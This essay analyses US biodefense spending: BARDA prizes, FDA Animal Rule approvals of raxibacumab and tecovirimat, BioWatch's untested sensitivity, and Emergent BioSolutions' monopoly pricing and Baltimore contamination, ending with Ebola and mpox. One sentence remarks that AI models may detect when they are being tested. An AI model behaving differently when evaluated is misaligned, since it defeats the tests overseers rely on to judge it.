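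Congress has been steadier than the White House. The administration also proposed cutting BioShield for 2026, but Congress raised it by $25 million. Congress has been slow, though, and the Senate committee released its 2027 bill in mid-November 2026, about seven weeks after the fiscal year began (KFF, *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations*, 2026).

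BARDA is also trying prizes, and in 2026 it launched a competition for antivirals that work against several viruses in the same family, such as the family that includes dengue, Zika and West Nile. In August, ASPR (2026) announced nine winners of the opening stage, who get $2.5 million each, and raised the total prize money from $100 million to $150 million. The next stage offers up to $52.5 million for reaching milestones, which leaves about half the money for later work.

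The opening round of these BARDA prizes works much like a grant, because winners receive the money to carry out the next set of experiments. Seven of the nine winners are universities or other nonprofit institutions, and the other two are the companies Neomorph and Shionogi. Prizes let BARDA support many teams cheaply, which suits early research, where about 8 percent of candidates succeed.

The prize money will not cover large trials of an antiviral, and the announcement includes no commitment to buy a resulting drug. Millions of people get dengue, many of them in poorer countries, so a successful drug would have some market even without a guaranteed buyer. A team that found a drug for a rarer virus would still depend on how much Congress gave BioShield that year.

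## How were products tested against attacks that had not happened?

The FDA normally approves a drug only after controlled trials show that patients who take it do better than similar patients who do not. Nobody can run such a trial for inhaled anthrax. Even in 2001 only 11 people fell ill from inhaling spores, and no one can predict where the next cases will appear. The only sure way to get patients would be to expose healthy volunteers to the spores, which would be unethical, as FDA's *Animal Rule Information* explains. Smallpox has no patients, since the last known case was in 1978.

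### What the Animal Rule requires

The FDA proposed an alternative in 1999 and completed it in May 2002, eight months after the first anthrax letters. Under the Animal Rule, the agency can accept animal studies as proof that a product works. FDA's *New Drug and Biological Drug Products* (2002) sets four conditions:

1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent harms the body and how the product prevents that harm.
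2. The product works in more than one species that should respond as humans do. One species is enough if scientists know it well enough to predict the human response.
3. The studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people need, usually survival.
4. Researchers know enough about how the product behaves in animals and in people to choose an effective human dose.

When a drug has been shown to work only in animals such as rabbits, understanding how it works is one of the main reasons to expect the same result in people. A company that can show in human trials that its drug works does not have to explain why. Quinine and the first smallpox vaccine were in use before anyone knew that germs cause disease.

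During the drafting, one commenter asked the FDA to accept repeated studies in a single species, partly because some viruses infect very few species. The FDA agreed only in part. Repeating a rabbit experiment makes the result in rabbits more certain but does little to show that people will respond the same way. The agency pointed to "countless examples of treatments with favorable effects in animals" that failed in humans.

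Companies must still test safety in human volunteers. They must also tell patients that the evidence of benefit comes from animals, and plan a study to run when doctors first use the product in an emergency. The FDA had meant to require that a new product improve on existing treatments. It dropped the idea after the anthrax letters because some patients cannot tolerate a given drug and supplies of any one drug may run short.

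### An antibody against anthrax toxin

Antibiotics kill anthrax bacteria but have no effect on the toxin the bacteria have already released. That may be why five of the 11 patients died despite antibiotics and intensive care. Immediately after the 2001 anthrax letters, Human Genome Sciences started work on raxibacumab, an antibody that binds to the part of the toxin that attaches to human cells. The company later sold the drug to the government. Scientists already knew how the toxin enters cells, so the company could readily explain how the drug worked.

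*Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax* (Tsai and Morris, 2015) describes tests in which researchers exposed rabbits and monkeys to about 200 times the dose of anthrax spores that kills half of the animals that receive it. Every untreated animal died, while 44 percent of the rabbits and 64 percent of the monkeys given the approved dose survived. These results would be very unlikely if raxibacumab had no effect.

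But doctors would give raxibacumab together with antibiotics, so the FDA wanted to know whether it worked better than antibiotics alone. Nearly all animals that got antibiotics early survived, which left almost no room for improvement. The researchers therefore waited until 84 hours after exposing a group of rabbits, when only 42 percent were still alive, and randomly divided the survivors into groups.

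| Treatment | Rabbits treated | Survived | Survivors per 100 rabbits originally exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic alone | 37 | 24 (65%) | 27 |
| Antibiotic and raxibacumab | 39 | 32 (82%) | 34 |

The last column combines the two survival rates with the 42 percent of rabbits that lived long enough to be treated. On these figures, the antibody saved about seven more rabbits for every 100 exposed, far fewer than the first studies might suggest. The difference between the two survival rates also fell short of the usual statistical standard (p = 0.07), with a rough 95 percent confidence interval from 2 percentage points worse with the antibody to 37 points better. The FDA's outside advisers still voted overwhelmingly that the combination would help patients. Their vote seems reasonable given the antibody's effect when used alone, but the combination had not clearly passed this test.

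To choose the dose of raxibacumab, researchers measured how much of the drug reached the blood of healthy volunteers and compared it with the levels that protected animals. More than 300 volunteers took the drug. Their side effects were mostly mild and no more frequent than with a placebo, apart from a few rashes. In December 2012, raxibacumab became the first biologic (a medicine made by living cells) that the FDA approved under the Animal Rule.

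The extra experiments, on delayed antibiotics and on brain damage in treated animals that died, took two years and cost more than $10 million. Tsai and Morris roughly estimate that the total time and cost were not vastly different from an ordinary drug's, though Tsai worked at BARDA, which had paid for the later development. GlaxoSmithKline, which by then owned the drug, wrote a plan to study patients if anyone ever needs it. The planned study has no untreated comparison group, so even a real attack might not show how much the antibody adds.

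### When doctors could check the animal evidence

Tecovirimat, the smallpox antiviral that SIGA sold to the stockpile, is a rare example of a drug from this route that researchers later tested in sick people. It stops the virus from forming the outer envelope it needs to spread through the body. The smallpox virus does not reliably cause a similar disease in animals, so researchers tested the drug against related viruses, using monkeypox in monkeys and rabbitpox in rabbits. At sufficient doses, more than 90 percent of the treated animals survived, while nearly all the untreated ones died. Researchers tested the drug's safety in 359 healthy volunteers. The FDA approved it in July 2018, seven years after HHS had agreed to buy it.

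The monkeypox virus also infects people, and the disease it causes, mpox, spread around the world in 2022. Doctors gave tecovirimat to thousands of Americans outside any trial, so there was no comparison group to show whether it helped. NIH and its partners then ran two trials in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking a placebo.

| | Democratic Republic of Congo | United States and other countries |
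|---|---|---|
| Patients | 597 adults and children in hospital, with the more dangerous type of the virus | About 400 adults with the type that spread in 2022, mostly mild or moderate cases |
| Assignment | Half to tecovirimat, half to placebo | Two-thirds to tecovirimat, one-third to placebo |
| Healing | Median of 7 days with the drug, 8 with placebo | 83% healed within four weeks with the drug, 84% with placebo |
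| Announced | August 2024 | December 2024, when NIH stopped enrollment early |

The one-day difference in Congo was small enough to be due to chance. About 1.7 percent of patients there died, whether or not they received the drug.

These results count against tecovirimat because the monkey studies used the same virus, but the trials measured something different. The monkeys received a huge dose of virus that would have killed nearly all of them without treatment, so researchers could see whether the drug kept them alive. Most people with mpox recover without it, and the Congo trial had only about ten deaths, too few to detect even a halving of the death rate. Timing may also matter. According to the drug's label, five of six monkeys survived when treatment started four days after infection, but only three of six when it started on day six. Many patients had been ill for several days before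 they joined a trial. SIGA pointed to better results in Congo among patients treated within a week of their first symptoms and among the most severe cases, but a company can often find a subgroup that did well in a disappointing trial.

Suppose an official gave tecovirimat a 70 percent chance of saving lives in a smallpox outbreak. Suppose also that a drug that works against smallpox had a 40 percent chance of failing in these trials, because mpox is much milder, while a useless drug had a 95 percent chance. The official should then lower the estimate to about 50 percent (0.28 / (0.28 + 0.285)). Someone who thinks mpox is a better guide to smallpox than this assumes should lower it further.

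### BioWatch

A drug company has to satisfy the FDA before it can claim that a product works, but no outside agency had to approve BioWatch, the network of air samplers meant to warn cities of a biological attack. President Bush announced BioWatch in January 2003, and DHS had samplers in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days by adapting existing equipment.

By 2015 the program had about 600 samplers in more than 30 jurisdictions and a budget of nearly $87 million a year, according to GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015). Each sampler draws air through a filter. Workers take the filter to a laboratory, which tests it for the DNA of five kinds of dangerous organism. Sampling takes up to 24 hours, transport up to four and analysis up to eight, so a warning could come as late as 36 hours after a release.

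Laboratories declared 149 detections between 2003 and 2014, and officials linked none of them to an attack or a threat to public health. Some were of organisms that live naturally in American soil or animals, so a test could be right even though there was no attack.

Those detections make a real warning harder to act on. They occur about 12 times a year. Assuming a 0.5 percent yearly chance of an attack and a 90 percent chance that BioWatch detects it, fewer than one detection in 2,500 would be an attack. Local health officials would have good reason to investigate before giving antibiotics to a whole city, and the investigation would use up some of the time the warning had gained.

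DHS officials told GAO that the system could detect an attack large enough to make 10,000 people ill. After 12 years, they had not worked out how sensitive a sampler must be to detect such an attack, so they had nothing to compare their test results with. They also could not test the system by releasing live anthrax in a city. Each of their main tests covered part of the problem.

| Test | What it measured | Main gap |
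|---|---|---|
| Dugway Proving Ground, 2013 | The smallest airborne amount the whole system could detect | Killed organisms in a chamber, without outdoor smoke or dust; four of the five agents |
| Dugway Proving Ground, 2013 | How much material and DNA laboratories recovered from filters | Killed organisms; hard to apply to the whole system |
| Edgewood Chemical Biological Center, 2010 | How well the sampler caught particles | A harmless stand-in for only one agent, anthrax |
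| Los Alamos National Laboratory, several years | Whether the DNA tests found the right organisms and ignored others | Purified or copied DNA, not air samples |

DHS relied on computer models to fill the gaps. But some models described ideal networks, with samplers in the best possible places. Others used data from a 2004 test of one agent on a somewhat different system.

Meanwhile DHS was trying to buy a successor, a third-generation system that would analyze the air inside the sampler and report within six hours. The Los Angeles Times (2012) described GAO's finding that DHS leaders had "established a course" toward the purchase by early 2008, before defining what the system was for. DHS tested two companies' devices in 2010 and 2011, and one dropped out after failing to meet a requirement. DHS canceled the project in April 2014 after concluding that faster results did not justify the cost.

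In 2015, GAO advised DHS to stop pursuing upgrades to BioWatch until it had set performance requirements, measured the existing system against them and stated how uncertain the results were. DHS agreed, but GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented. DHS did get better at stopping weak projects. In 2018 it dropped a plan to enhance BioWatch, and in March 2024 it abandoned a full replacement after tests showed the key technologies were too immature. Those cancellations avoided a repeat of the VaxGen purchase but left the old samplers in place.

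### Where BioWatch stands in 2026

*American Biodefense* (Friedrichs et al., 2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says BioWatch was last updated in 2011. It recommends shutting BioWatch down and having the CDC combine wastewater testing, genetic sequencing and samples from travelers instead. Such a network would also detect natural outbreaks, which would let its operators see how well it works.

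The DHS office that ran BioWatch no longer exists. Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026) reports that its staff, money and duties went to other parts of the department after Congress passed the fiscal 2026 spending law. The president's fiscal 2027 request would pay for BioWatch and place the office inside the federal cybersecurity agency, according to AFCEA, a defense technology association.

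DHS researchers are trying again to improve detection of biological threats. *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that their deputy head promised the investments in September 2026. About 16 detection technologies are already being tested in boxes in New York subway stations, and officials may add sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle. DHS is also offering nearly $1 million in prizes for software that can spot unfamiliar organisms in environmental DNA, with up to $10,000 for each of the eight finalists (Newsroom America, *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists*, 2026). The subway tests should help, since equipment that works in a clean chamber may fail in a dusty tunnel, but DHS has not announced a replacement for BioWatch.

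*Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* (Mauroni, 2026) gives three reasons why the old system has lasted so long. Industry offered better equipment, but it cost more and DHS lacked the means to test it properly. Congress also held back money. Nobody wanted to shut down a flawed system that might still catch an attack, because they would be blamed if one followed.

### Paying for what the buyer can see

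If a blood pressure drug doesn't work, doctors and insurers may notice within a few years. A buyer of smallpox drugs or anthrax detectors may wait decades to find out whether they work, and then find out during a disaster. In the meantime, officials can count treatment courses in a warehouse, approvals, and cities with samplers. They end up paying for these things, so a seller has little reason to improve anything else.

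The Animal Rule limits this problem better than the early BioWatch program did. The FDA published its conditions before companies applied, and it could demand new experiments, as it did with raxibacumab. DHS chose, deployed and judged its own system without a standard that the system could fail. Even good tests can mislead if their conditions differ from real use. Tests of AI models can have the same problem, because the models may detect when they are being tested.

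The usual reply, that weak evidence is better than none when the threat is severe, is persuasive for tecovirimat. Smallpox killed about 30 percent of unvaccinated patients. If the drug has a 50 percent chance of halving that rate, and otherwise does nothing, it would save 7.5 of every 100 patients on average, at about $255 a course and with few known side effects. A doctor in a smallpox outbreak should use it. Tsai and Morris add that without the Animal Rule such drugs would remain experimental and so be harder to distribute in an emergency.

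But officials who believe they already have a treatment may stop looking for a better one. With smallpox they kept looking, and in 2021 the FDA approved a second antiviral, Tembexa, which attacks the virus in a different way. Its approval also depended on animal studies with related viruses.

The reply is weaker for BioWatch, because DHS could have obtained much better evidence. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance each year of an attack in a covered city, and a timely warning would save 5,000 people. If BioWatch detects 90 percent of such attacks, it saves about 22 lives a year on average, at $3.9 million each. If it detects 20 percent, it saves five, at $17 million each. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million, so the program would be well worth its cost in the first case and a poor use of money in the second. Nobody can measure the chance of an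 attack, but DHS could have narrowed the range of plausible detection rates by releasing measured amounts of harmless organisms outdoors. The Navy had already released one such organism outdoors and shown that BioWatch could detect it, but had not varied the amount in a way that would show the smallest amount the system could detect.

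## What happened when the government depended on one supplier?

Only one company, Emergent BioSolutions of Maryland, was licensed to sell anthrax vaccine, so officials who could not see how well the vaccine worked could not compare rival offers either. Under its earlier name, BioPort, the company bought the license for BioThrax from the State of Michigan in 1998 for $25 million, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2021). HHS began buying BioThrax for civilians in 2005 as a stopgap while it waited for a better vaccine from VaxGen, and kept buying it after VaxGen's contract collapsed.

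### Bargaining with a single seller

When there is one buyer and one seller, the price can settle anywhere between two limits. The lower limit is what the company needs to keep its factory open. The upper limit is the most the government would pay rather than go without, or the cost of getting the product elsewhere if that is less.

Suppose a vaccine factory costs $60 million a year to run, plus $5 for each dose, and the government wants 9 million doses a year. The company needs at least $11.67 a dose to break even. If the government would pay up to $45 and the two sides split the difference, the price is about $28. If another company could supply the vaccine for $20, the government would pay no more than that, and splitting the difference gives about $16.

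The government also has some power, because a company with one large customer cannot easily walk away. But HHS had no substitute for BioThrax, its doses kept expiring, and officials would have had to explain an empty stockpile after an attack.

The table shows what HHS agreed to pay. The figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Vaccine Costs High, Yet Uncertainties Are Many*, CIDRAP News' *HHS orders 18 million doses of anthrax vaccine* (2007), Powers's *Emergent BioSolutions Lands $1.25B BioThrax Contract* (2011), and BARDA's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract*. The public copy of the BARDA document shows the total and the quantity, but the price per dose is blacked out.

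| Contract | Doses | Value | Price per dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioThrax, May 2005 | 5 million | $123 million | $24.60 |
| BioThrax, September 2007 | 18.75 million | $400 million, before bonuses | $21.33 |
| BioThrax, October 2011 | 44.75 million | Up to $1.25 billion | $27.93 |
| Cyfendus (the replacement), November 2023 | 2.8 million | $75 million | $26.57 |

The House subcommittee accused Emergent of raising the price by 800 percent, from about $3.35 a dose in 1998 to more than $30 in 2021. That is accurate, but most of the increase came before the stockpile's first purchase. Between 2005 and 2011 the price rose 14 percent, about as much as consumer prices did. The 1998 price may also have been too low to maintain a modern factory. Emergent's production costs, which the subcommittee asked for, would show how much of the price was profit.

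VaxGen's price is the best clue to how competition might have affected prices. VaxGen agreed to charge $11.70 a dose, and six months later HHS paid more than twice that for the older vaccine. But VaxGen's order was 15 times larger, and the company may have bid too low.

### Doses that expire

Vaccine expires, so HHS must keep replacing its stockpile. Each year it must replace the number of doses it holds divided by the shelf life in years. In 2007, HHS still wanted 75 million doses of a new vaccine. At BioThrax's 2007 price and three-year shelf life, keeping that many doses in stock would have cost about $533 million a year. A four-year shelf life would have cut the cost to $400 million.

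HHS therefore promised Emergent a bonus of about $34 million if the FDA extended BioThrax's shelf life to four years, which the FDA did in 2009. On the 2007 figures, this was a good deal for the government. The bonus added $1.81 to the price of a dose, but the longer shelf life cut the cost per year of usable life from $7.11 to $5.79. HHS kept about three-quarters of the saving. The House subcommittee nevertheless cited the change as a case of Emergent using a saving to justify a higher price.

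HHS could also have wasted fewer doses. GAO found in October 2007 that vaccine worth more than $12 million had expired. Another $123 million worth would expire in 2008, and $106 million worth in 2009. Meanwhile, the military was buying its own BioThrax to vaccinate troops. GAO proposed a single inventory in which the military would use the oldest doses well before their expiration dates and Emergent would replace them with fresh ones.

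The two departments had discussed this in 2004 and named three obstacles:

- HHS doubted that the Defense Department could transfer money to it for the vaccine. The Defense Department replied that it already bought smallpox vaccine from HHS that way.
- The departments used different legal powers to protect the manufacturer from the cost of injuries. The Defense Department thought this might need new legislation, but GAO pointed out that either power could cover either department.
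- Troops receive the vaccine at bases around the world, which complicates delivery. A Defense Department official agreed that this was solvable.

None of these seems a good reason for three years of delay, and the departments did set up a shared inventory in March 2008. But rotation saves only as many doses as the military uses. In January 2024 the Defense Department signed a ten-year BioThrax contract worth $235.8 million, according to JPEO-CBRND (2024), its office for chemical and biological defense. At recent prices, that would buy somewhat less than a million doses a year. HHS's 2011 contract averaged 9 million doses a year, so today's military could use only about a tenth of purchases on that scale.

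Anthrax vaccine took nearly half of the stockpile's budget through most of the 2010s, according to the House subcommittee, and more than $370 million in 2020. The 2011 contract supports the first figure, since it averaged $250 million a year when Congress was giving the stockpile roughly $500 million to $600 million. Robert Kadlec, who ran the HHS preparedness office from 2017 to 2021, conceded that if he could spend less on anthrax, "I could buy more N95s" and ventilators. A price one-third lower would have freed about $120 million in 2020. The number of doses mattered as much as the price, and HHS had set that number by planning for a severe attack without estimating how likely one was.

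### A new vaccine from the same company

In 2010, BARDA agreed to pay Emergent up to $186.6 million over five years to resume work on a genetically engineered anthrax vaccine, according to Defense Daily's *HHS Awards Emergent BioSolutions Potential $187M for New Anthrax Vaccine*. Emergent had bought VaxGen's version two years earlier. BARDA was paying the only licensed supplier to develop a competitor to its own vaccine, BioThrax. Emergent had a commercial reason not to hurry, since each year of delay was another year of BioThrax sales, but the new vaccine also had real stability problems.

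Cyfendus, the replacement that reached the stockpile, is BioThrax with an added ingredient. HHS started buying it in fiscal 2019, four years before it was licensed. The FDA approved it in July 2023 under the Animal Rule, Fierce Pharma reported. Cyfendus improves on BioThrax because a person already exposed to anthrax needs two doses instead of three. At the prices in the table, protecting one person costs about $53, down from $84. Doctors have since used it after inhalation anthrax exposures in Wyoming, CIDRAP reports.

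HHS got a better vaccine but still had one supplier. It has also come to depend on Emergent for protection against other threats, because the company bought Cangene, the maker of the botulism antitoxin, in 2014, the anthrax antibody raxibacumab and the smallpox vaccine ACAM2000 in 2017, and the smallpox antiviral Tembexa in 2022. In March 2026 Emergent won an HHS contract worth about $54 million for CNJ-016, a treatment for complications of smallpox vaccination (Baker, *Emergent BioSolutions Gets $60m in Smallpox Contracts*, 2026).

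### What the lobbying bought

Emergent spent an average of $3 million a year on lobbying in the decade to 2021, according to a New York Times article reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2021). AstraZeneca and Bristol Myers Squibb spent about the same, though each had at least 17 times Emergent's revenue. In the first three months of 2021, Emergent spent $1.47 million and used more than two dozen lobbyists from ten firms.

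These sums are small compared with the contracts. The 2011 order and the follow-on purchases described in Fitzhugh's *U.S. federal agencies pledge up to $1.1B for Emergent Biosolutions' anthrax vaccine* (2016) were together worth up to $2.35 billion, and ten years of lobbying cost about 1.3 percent of that. If lobbying raised the chance of winning a $1.25 billion contract by one percentage point, it would add $12.5 million in expected sales, enough to pay for four years of lobbying. A company whose income depends on one buyer therefore has a strong reason to lobby even if lobbying rarely works.

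That explains why Emergent lobbied, but it is not evidence that lobbying changed what HHS bought. Investigators looked most closely at Kadlec, who had consulted for Emergent until 2015. *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021), a memo by the House subcommittee's staff, reports fees of at least $360,000. After Kadlec took office, HHS moved control of the stockpile from the CDC to Kadlec's office, a change Emergent had encouraged. The office then awarded the company about $3 billion in long-term contracts.

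This was a serious conflict of interest, but HHS has bought anthrax vaccine from Emergent under every president since George W. Bush, and no other company had a license. Lobbying probably had little effect on the choice of supplier once VaxGen was gone. It could more easily have affected how many doses HHS ordered, which was a matter of judgment.

### What a second supplier would have cost

Emergent's defenders can point out that larger companies did not want the work. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wrote that no large drug company bid for the 2004 anthrax vaccine contract because it was "simply too much of a gamble."

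They can also argue that the only factory would have closed without steady orders from HHS. Emergent receives about $24 million a year from its current military contract. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that keeping a vaccine plant ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year, according to officials at BARDA and at one such plant. If the anthrax plant's costs are similar, military orders alone could not support it. This is a good argument for buying regularly from Emergent, but it does not justify any particular price.

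By the same figures, a second supplier would have cost roughly $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion, about half of what the 2011 and 2016 orders were worth. Developing another vaccine might have cost the $187 million that BARDA offered in 2010. In 2007, GAO's industry experts thought a vaccine at a fairly advanced stage had a 30 percent chance of success. At those odds, the government would have spent about $620 million on average for each success. Keeping a second factory ready for ten years would have added $300 million to $600 million.

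To recover that cost over 90 million doses, competition would have had to lower the price from $28 a dose to between $14 and $18. VaxGen's bid suggests this was possible, but it was far from certain. Insurance against a long shutdown is a better reason to pay for a second supplier. If the only factory has a 3 percent chance of a long shutdown each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 26 percent.

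The United States may now have a cheaper option. In April 2025, South Korea approved Barythrax, which BioWorld reports is the first genetically engineered anthrax vaccine cleared in any country. The FDA would still have to approve it, and the factory is abroad, but the United States would not have to pay for the two or three failures it could otherwise expect before a success.

### Three factories with little to make

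HHS did pay for extra factories, mainly for pandemic influenza. In 2009, most of the vaccine against a new flu strain arrived after the virus had spread, so in 2012 BARDA signed contracts for three Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing. Each had to be able to make 50 million doses of flu vaccine within four months of a pandemic starting. Between emergencies, the centers were to make small batches for other companies' trials and train workers.

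| Center | Federal money for building and training | Center's own share | Federal orders before COVID-19 | Federal orders during COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent, Baltimore | $137 million | $62 million | $32 million | $506 million |
| Texas A&M University | $177 million | $112 million | $1 million | $272 million |
| CSL Seqirus, North Carolina | $90 million | $31 million | None | None; it left in 2018 |

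BARDA spent about $400 million creating the centers and then gave them an average of $4 million a year in work. When a team from BARDA and the Defense Department checked in 2018, two of the three centers were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7 percent. The Defense Department's own plant was using 38 percent.

Private customers stayed away because they feared that the government would push them out in an emergency, and because the centers had no record of making FDA-approved products. BARDA sought money to keep the centers ready, but HHS left the money out of its budgets for fiscal 2018 through 2020. BARDA avoided officially declaring the centers ready to help other companies, because it would then have owed the centers fees it could not pay.

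The lack of orders also hid problems. BARDA officials told GAO that a plant that isn't making anything is difficult to judge, so their inspections were limited. Officials at two centers said BARDA gave them unclear guidance on their proposals for finding work.

Emergent BioSolutions (2026) argues that governments should pay to keep factories running between emergencies, as the European Union does through its EU FAB network. The company would benefit from this policy, but the centers' record supports the argument, because workers cannot learn to make vaccine reliably in a factory that isn't making any.

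### The Baltimore plant

In May 2020, HHS gave Emergent a $628 million order under its Baltimore contract, mostly to reserve factory space for COVID-19 vaccines. The plant was soon making both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines.

HHS had clear warnings about Emergent's plant. In April 2020, BARDA auditors found "substantial evidence" that it did not follow federal manufacturing standards, and FDA inspectors found poorly trained staff and inadequate separation between work areas. Kadlec later told House investigators that no one had passed on these findings before the award. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a House staff report, quotes a June 2020 email in which Emergent's head of manufacturing told a colleague that "room to improve" was "a huge understatement".

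Microbes contaminated several batches in late 2020. In March 2021, Johnson & Johnson found that one of its batches contained material from AstraZeneca's vaccine. A Johnson & Johnson representative blamed workers who had not decontaminated themselves or disposed of waste properly. Investigators also learned that Emergent employees had removed tags marking a possible quality problem from two containers before an FDA visit in February, then put them back that evening.

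Production stopped in April 2021 and resumed that August. The May 2022 staff report counted nearly 400 million lost doses, and the House subcommittee's August 2022 update added 135 million more.

| What happened to the doses | Millions of doses |
|---|---|
| Made before the halt, then destroyed for poor quality | 240 |
| Made before the halt, expired in quarantine | 60 |
| Made before the halt, released by the FDA | 180 |
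| Made after the restart, all rejected | 225 |

Emergent lost about 525 million of 705 million doses. No contaminated doses reached the public. The report came from staff working for Democrats who were investigating a Trump administration contract, but it relies on the companies' own emails and records. In 2022, regulators in Canada, South Africa and the European Union also found that the Baltimore plant failed their standards. An Emergent spokesman said the company had been "forthcoming with the FDA," KFF Health News reported. Emergent makes its anthrax vaccine in Michigan, so the problems in Baltimore did not interrupt that supply.

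BARDA officials thought years without regular work had left the centers unprepared for large-scale production. That is probably part of the explanation, but Emergent had received far more work than Texas A&M, where auditors found lapses in record keeping and risk assessment. Emergent's executives also signed contracts with both vaccine companies despite knowing about the quality problems.

The payment terms made things worse. HHS paid Emergent about $27 million a month to reserve space at Baltimore and two other sites, whether or not they made any vaccine. One month's fee was close to the $30 million that a year of readiness might have cost at a single plant. Emergent's chief financial officer told investors that reserving the space involved minimal costs. The contract required the plant to meet manufacturing standards, but HHS withheld money only after it learned of the contamination. By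 the time HHS ended the contract in November 2021, it had paid $330 million. HHS did not ask for a refund, because the FDA had cleared some of the doses.

A monthly fee can keep a factory ready, but the government should pay it only while the factory passes inspection. The government should also require the factory to produce regularly, so that inspectors can check its work.

### The successor

HHS is replacing the centers with the Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing Preparedness Consortium, or BioMaP, a group of companies and other organizations that can compete for orders. BARDA hopes that established manufacturers will join and keep their staff in practice with ordinary commercial work, so the government would pay less to keep them ready. In 2022 it set a goal of making enough vaccine for every American within 130 days of identifying a pandemic threat.

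When GAO examined the plan in 2023, BioMaP had no dedicated funding. BARDA had half the contracting staff it needed, and only 13 of its roughly 80 contracting officers could manage the flexible agreements BioMaP would use. Officials at one of the old centers said the consortium would be an "on-paper" exercise without regular orders.

GAO recommended that BARDA track such risks systematically. It closed the recommendation as implemented after BARDA supplied a risk-management plan in September 2025 and evidence in May 2026 that BioMaP was using a tracking tool. BARDA had also known about the old centers' main problem, which was how to pay for regular production in years without an emergency, and had asked for money to fix it. BioMaP will need to solve the same problem.

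## Did the spending help when real outbreaks came?

The countermeasure program has not had to respond to a large biological attack since 2001, but parts of it were used in three natural outbreaks. Ebola had been on the DHS threat list since 2006, the mpox virus is closely related to the smallpox virus, and COVID-19 was caused by a previously unknown virus. The value of the earlier spending in each outbreak depends on what it had already paid for, how soon doctors could use the results, and what would probably have happened without it.

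### Ebola

When an Ebola epidemic began in West Africa at the end of 2013, there was no licensed vaccine or treatment. The US military's Defense Threat Reduction Agency had allocated $300 million over the previous decade to countermeasures against Ebola and similar diseases. *Offering patients more* (Rojek and Horby, 2017) reports that military agencies had also helped to pay for all the most advanced drug candidates. BioShield had bought nothing for Ebola. *Strengthening the Cost Effectiveness of Medical Countermeasure Development Against Rare Biological Threats* (Johnson, Belin and colleagues, 2017) reports that 44 percent of BioShield's purchases through 2013 were for anthrax, 33 percent for smallpox, and the rest for botulism, radiation and nerve agents.

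No one had run a clinical trial of an Ebola drug. A safety trial of one candidate was registered but ended in 2012, before enrolling anyone, because government money ran short. Two other candidates had saved every monkey in tests whose results were still unpublished. BARDA staff later blamed too little money, uncertainty about what the FDA would require, and the difficulty of work in the highest-containment laboratories (Espeland, Tsai and colleagues (2018), in *Safeguarding against Ebola*). The figures in *Ebola research funding*, which are not limited to biodefense money, show where the work had stopped.

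| Type of research | 1997–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | $444 million | $79 million |
| Clinical trials | $117 million | $209 million |
| Product development | $1 million | $73 million |
| Public health and other research | $39 million | $75 million |
| Total | $600 million | $435 million |

The vaccine that eventually worked came from Canada's public health agency, whose scientists had built it as a defense against bioterrorism. The agency and the US Defense Department had also paid a German manufacturer to make doses fit for human use. Coller, Lapps and colleagues, who work for the vaccine's maker, Merck, call those doses pivotal in *Lessons Learned from the Development and Roll-Out* (2022). Safety trials began in October 2014 and larger trials four months later. By mid-December 2014, the World Health Organization had received reports of 18,600 of the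 epidemic's roughly 28,000 cases.

In Guinea, researchers vaccinated the contacts of each new patient, and the contacts of those contacts. They chose at random which groups got the vaccine immediately and which waited 21 days. *Public health round-up* reports that none of the 5,837 people vaccinated fell ill ten or more days afterward, compared with 23 cases among unvaccinated people. The 95 percent confidence interval for the vaccine's efficacy ran from 69 to 100 percent. Small safety trials of existing doses before the epidemic could have let the larger trials start up to four months sooner, near the epidemic's peak.

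The two antibody treatments took longer. *The Evolution of Medical Countermeasures for Ebola Virus Disease* (Crozier, Britson and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that started in the Democratic Republic of Congo four months after officials declared an outbreak there in 2018. About 34 percent of patients given Inmazeb and 35 percent of those given Ebanga died, compared with 50 percent of those given ZMapp, an older antibody mixture and one of the drugs that had saved every monkey. Neither Inmazeb nor Ebanga was among the seven leading candidates that Rojek and Horby list for early 2014. Regeneron developed Inmazeb during the West African epidemic, with BARDA funding from 2015. Ebanga began as an antibody from a survivor's blood.

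The new antibodies prevented about 150 more deaths per 1,000 patients than ZMapp did. If they had existed in 2014 and had reached half of West Africa's patients, they might have prevented about 2,100 of the 11,000 deaths. Half is optimistic, since only 32 of 130 patients received either drug in a 2020 outbreak in Congo. At that rate, the antibodies might have prevented about 1,000 deaths in West Africa. A vaccine ready at the start could have prevented more deaths by preventing cases.

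Without biodefense money there would probably have been few candidate vaccines and drugs to test, because Ebola had almost no paying patients. There would also have been fewer of the shared laboratory tests and animal models that a US interagency group had been building since before 2012 (Kilgore and Nuzum, 2012, *An Interagency Collaboration to Facilitate Development of Filovirus Medical Countermeasures*). Cases were already falling when the vaccine trials began, and a trial of ZMapp ran out of patients before it could show clearly whether the drug worked. A delay of a few more months might have left the vaccine unproven until the next large outbreak. The earlier spending mostly helped people who faced Ebola after 2016.

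### Mpox

The United States had a licensed vaccine when the 2022 mpox outbreak began, but very few usable doses. BARDA had supported Bavarian Nordic's Jynneos as a safer smallpox vaccine, and the FDA approved it for both smallpox and mpox in 2019. About 28 million doses had expired by 2017, and officials chose to fund a freeze-dried version with a longer shelf life instead of replacing the expired doses. In May 2022 the stockpile had about 2,400 usable doses, enough for 1,200 people, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US let 28m monkeypox vaccine doses expire*, which summarizes New York Times reporting.

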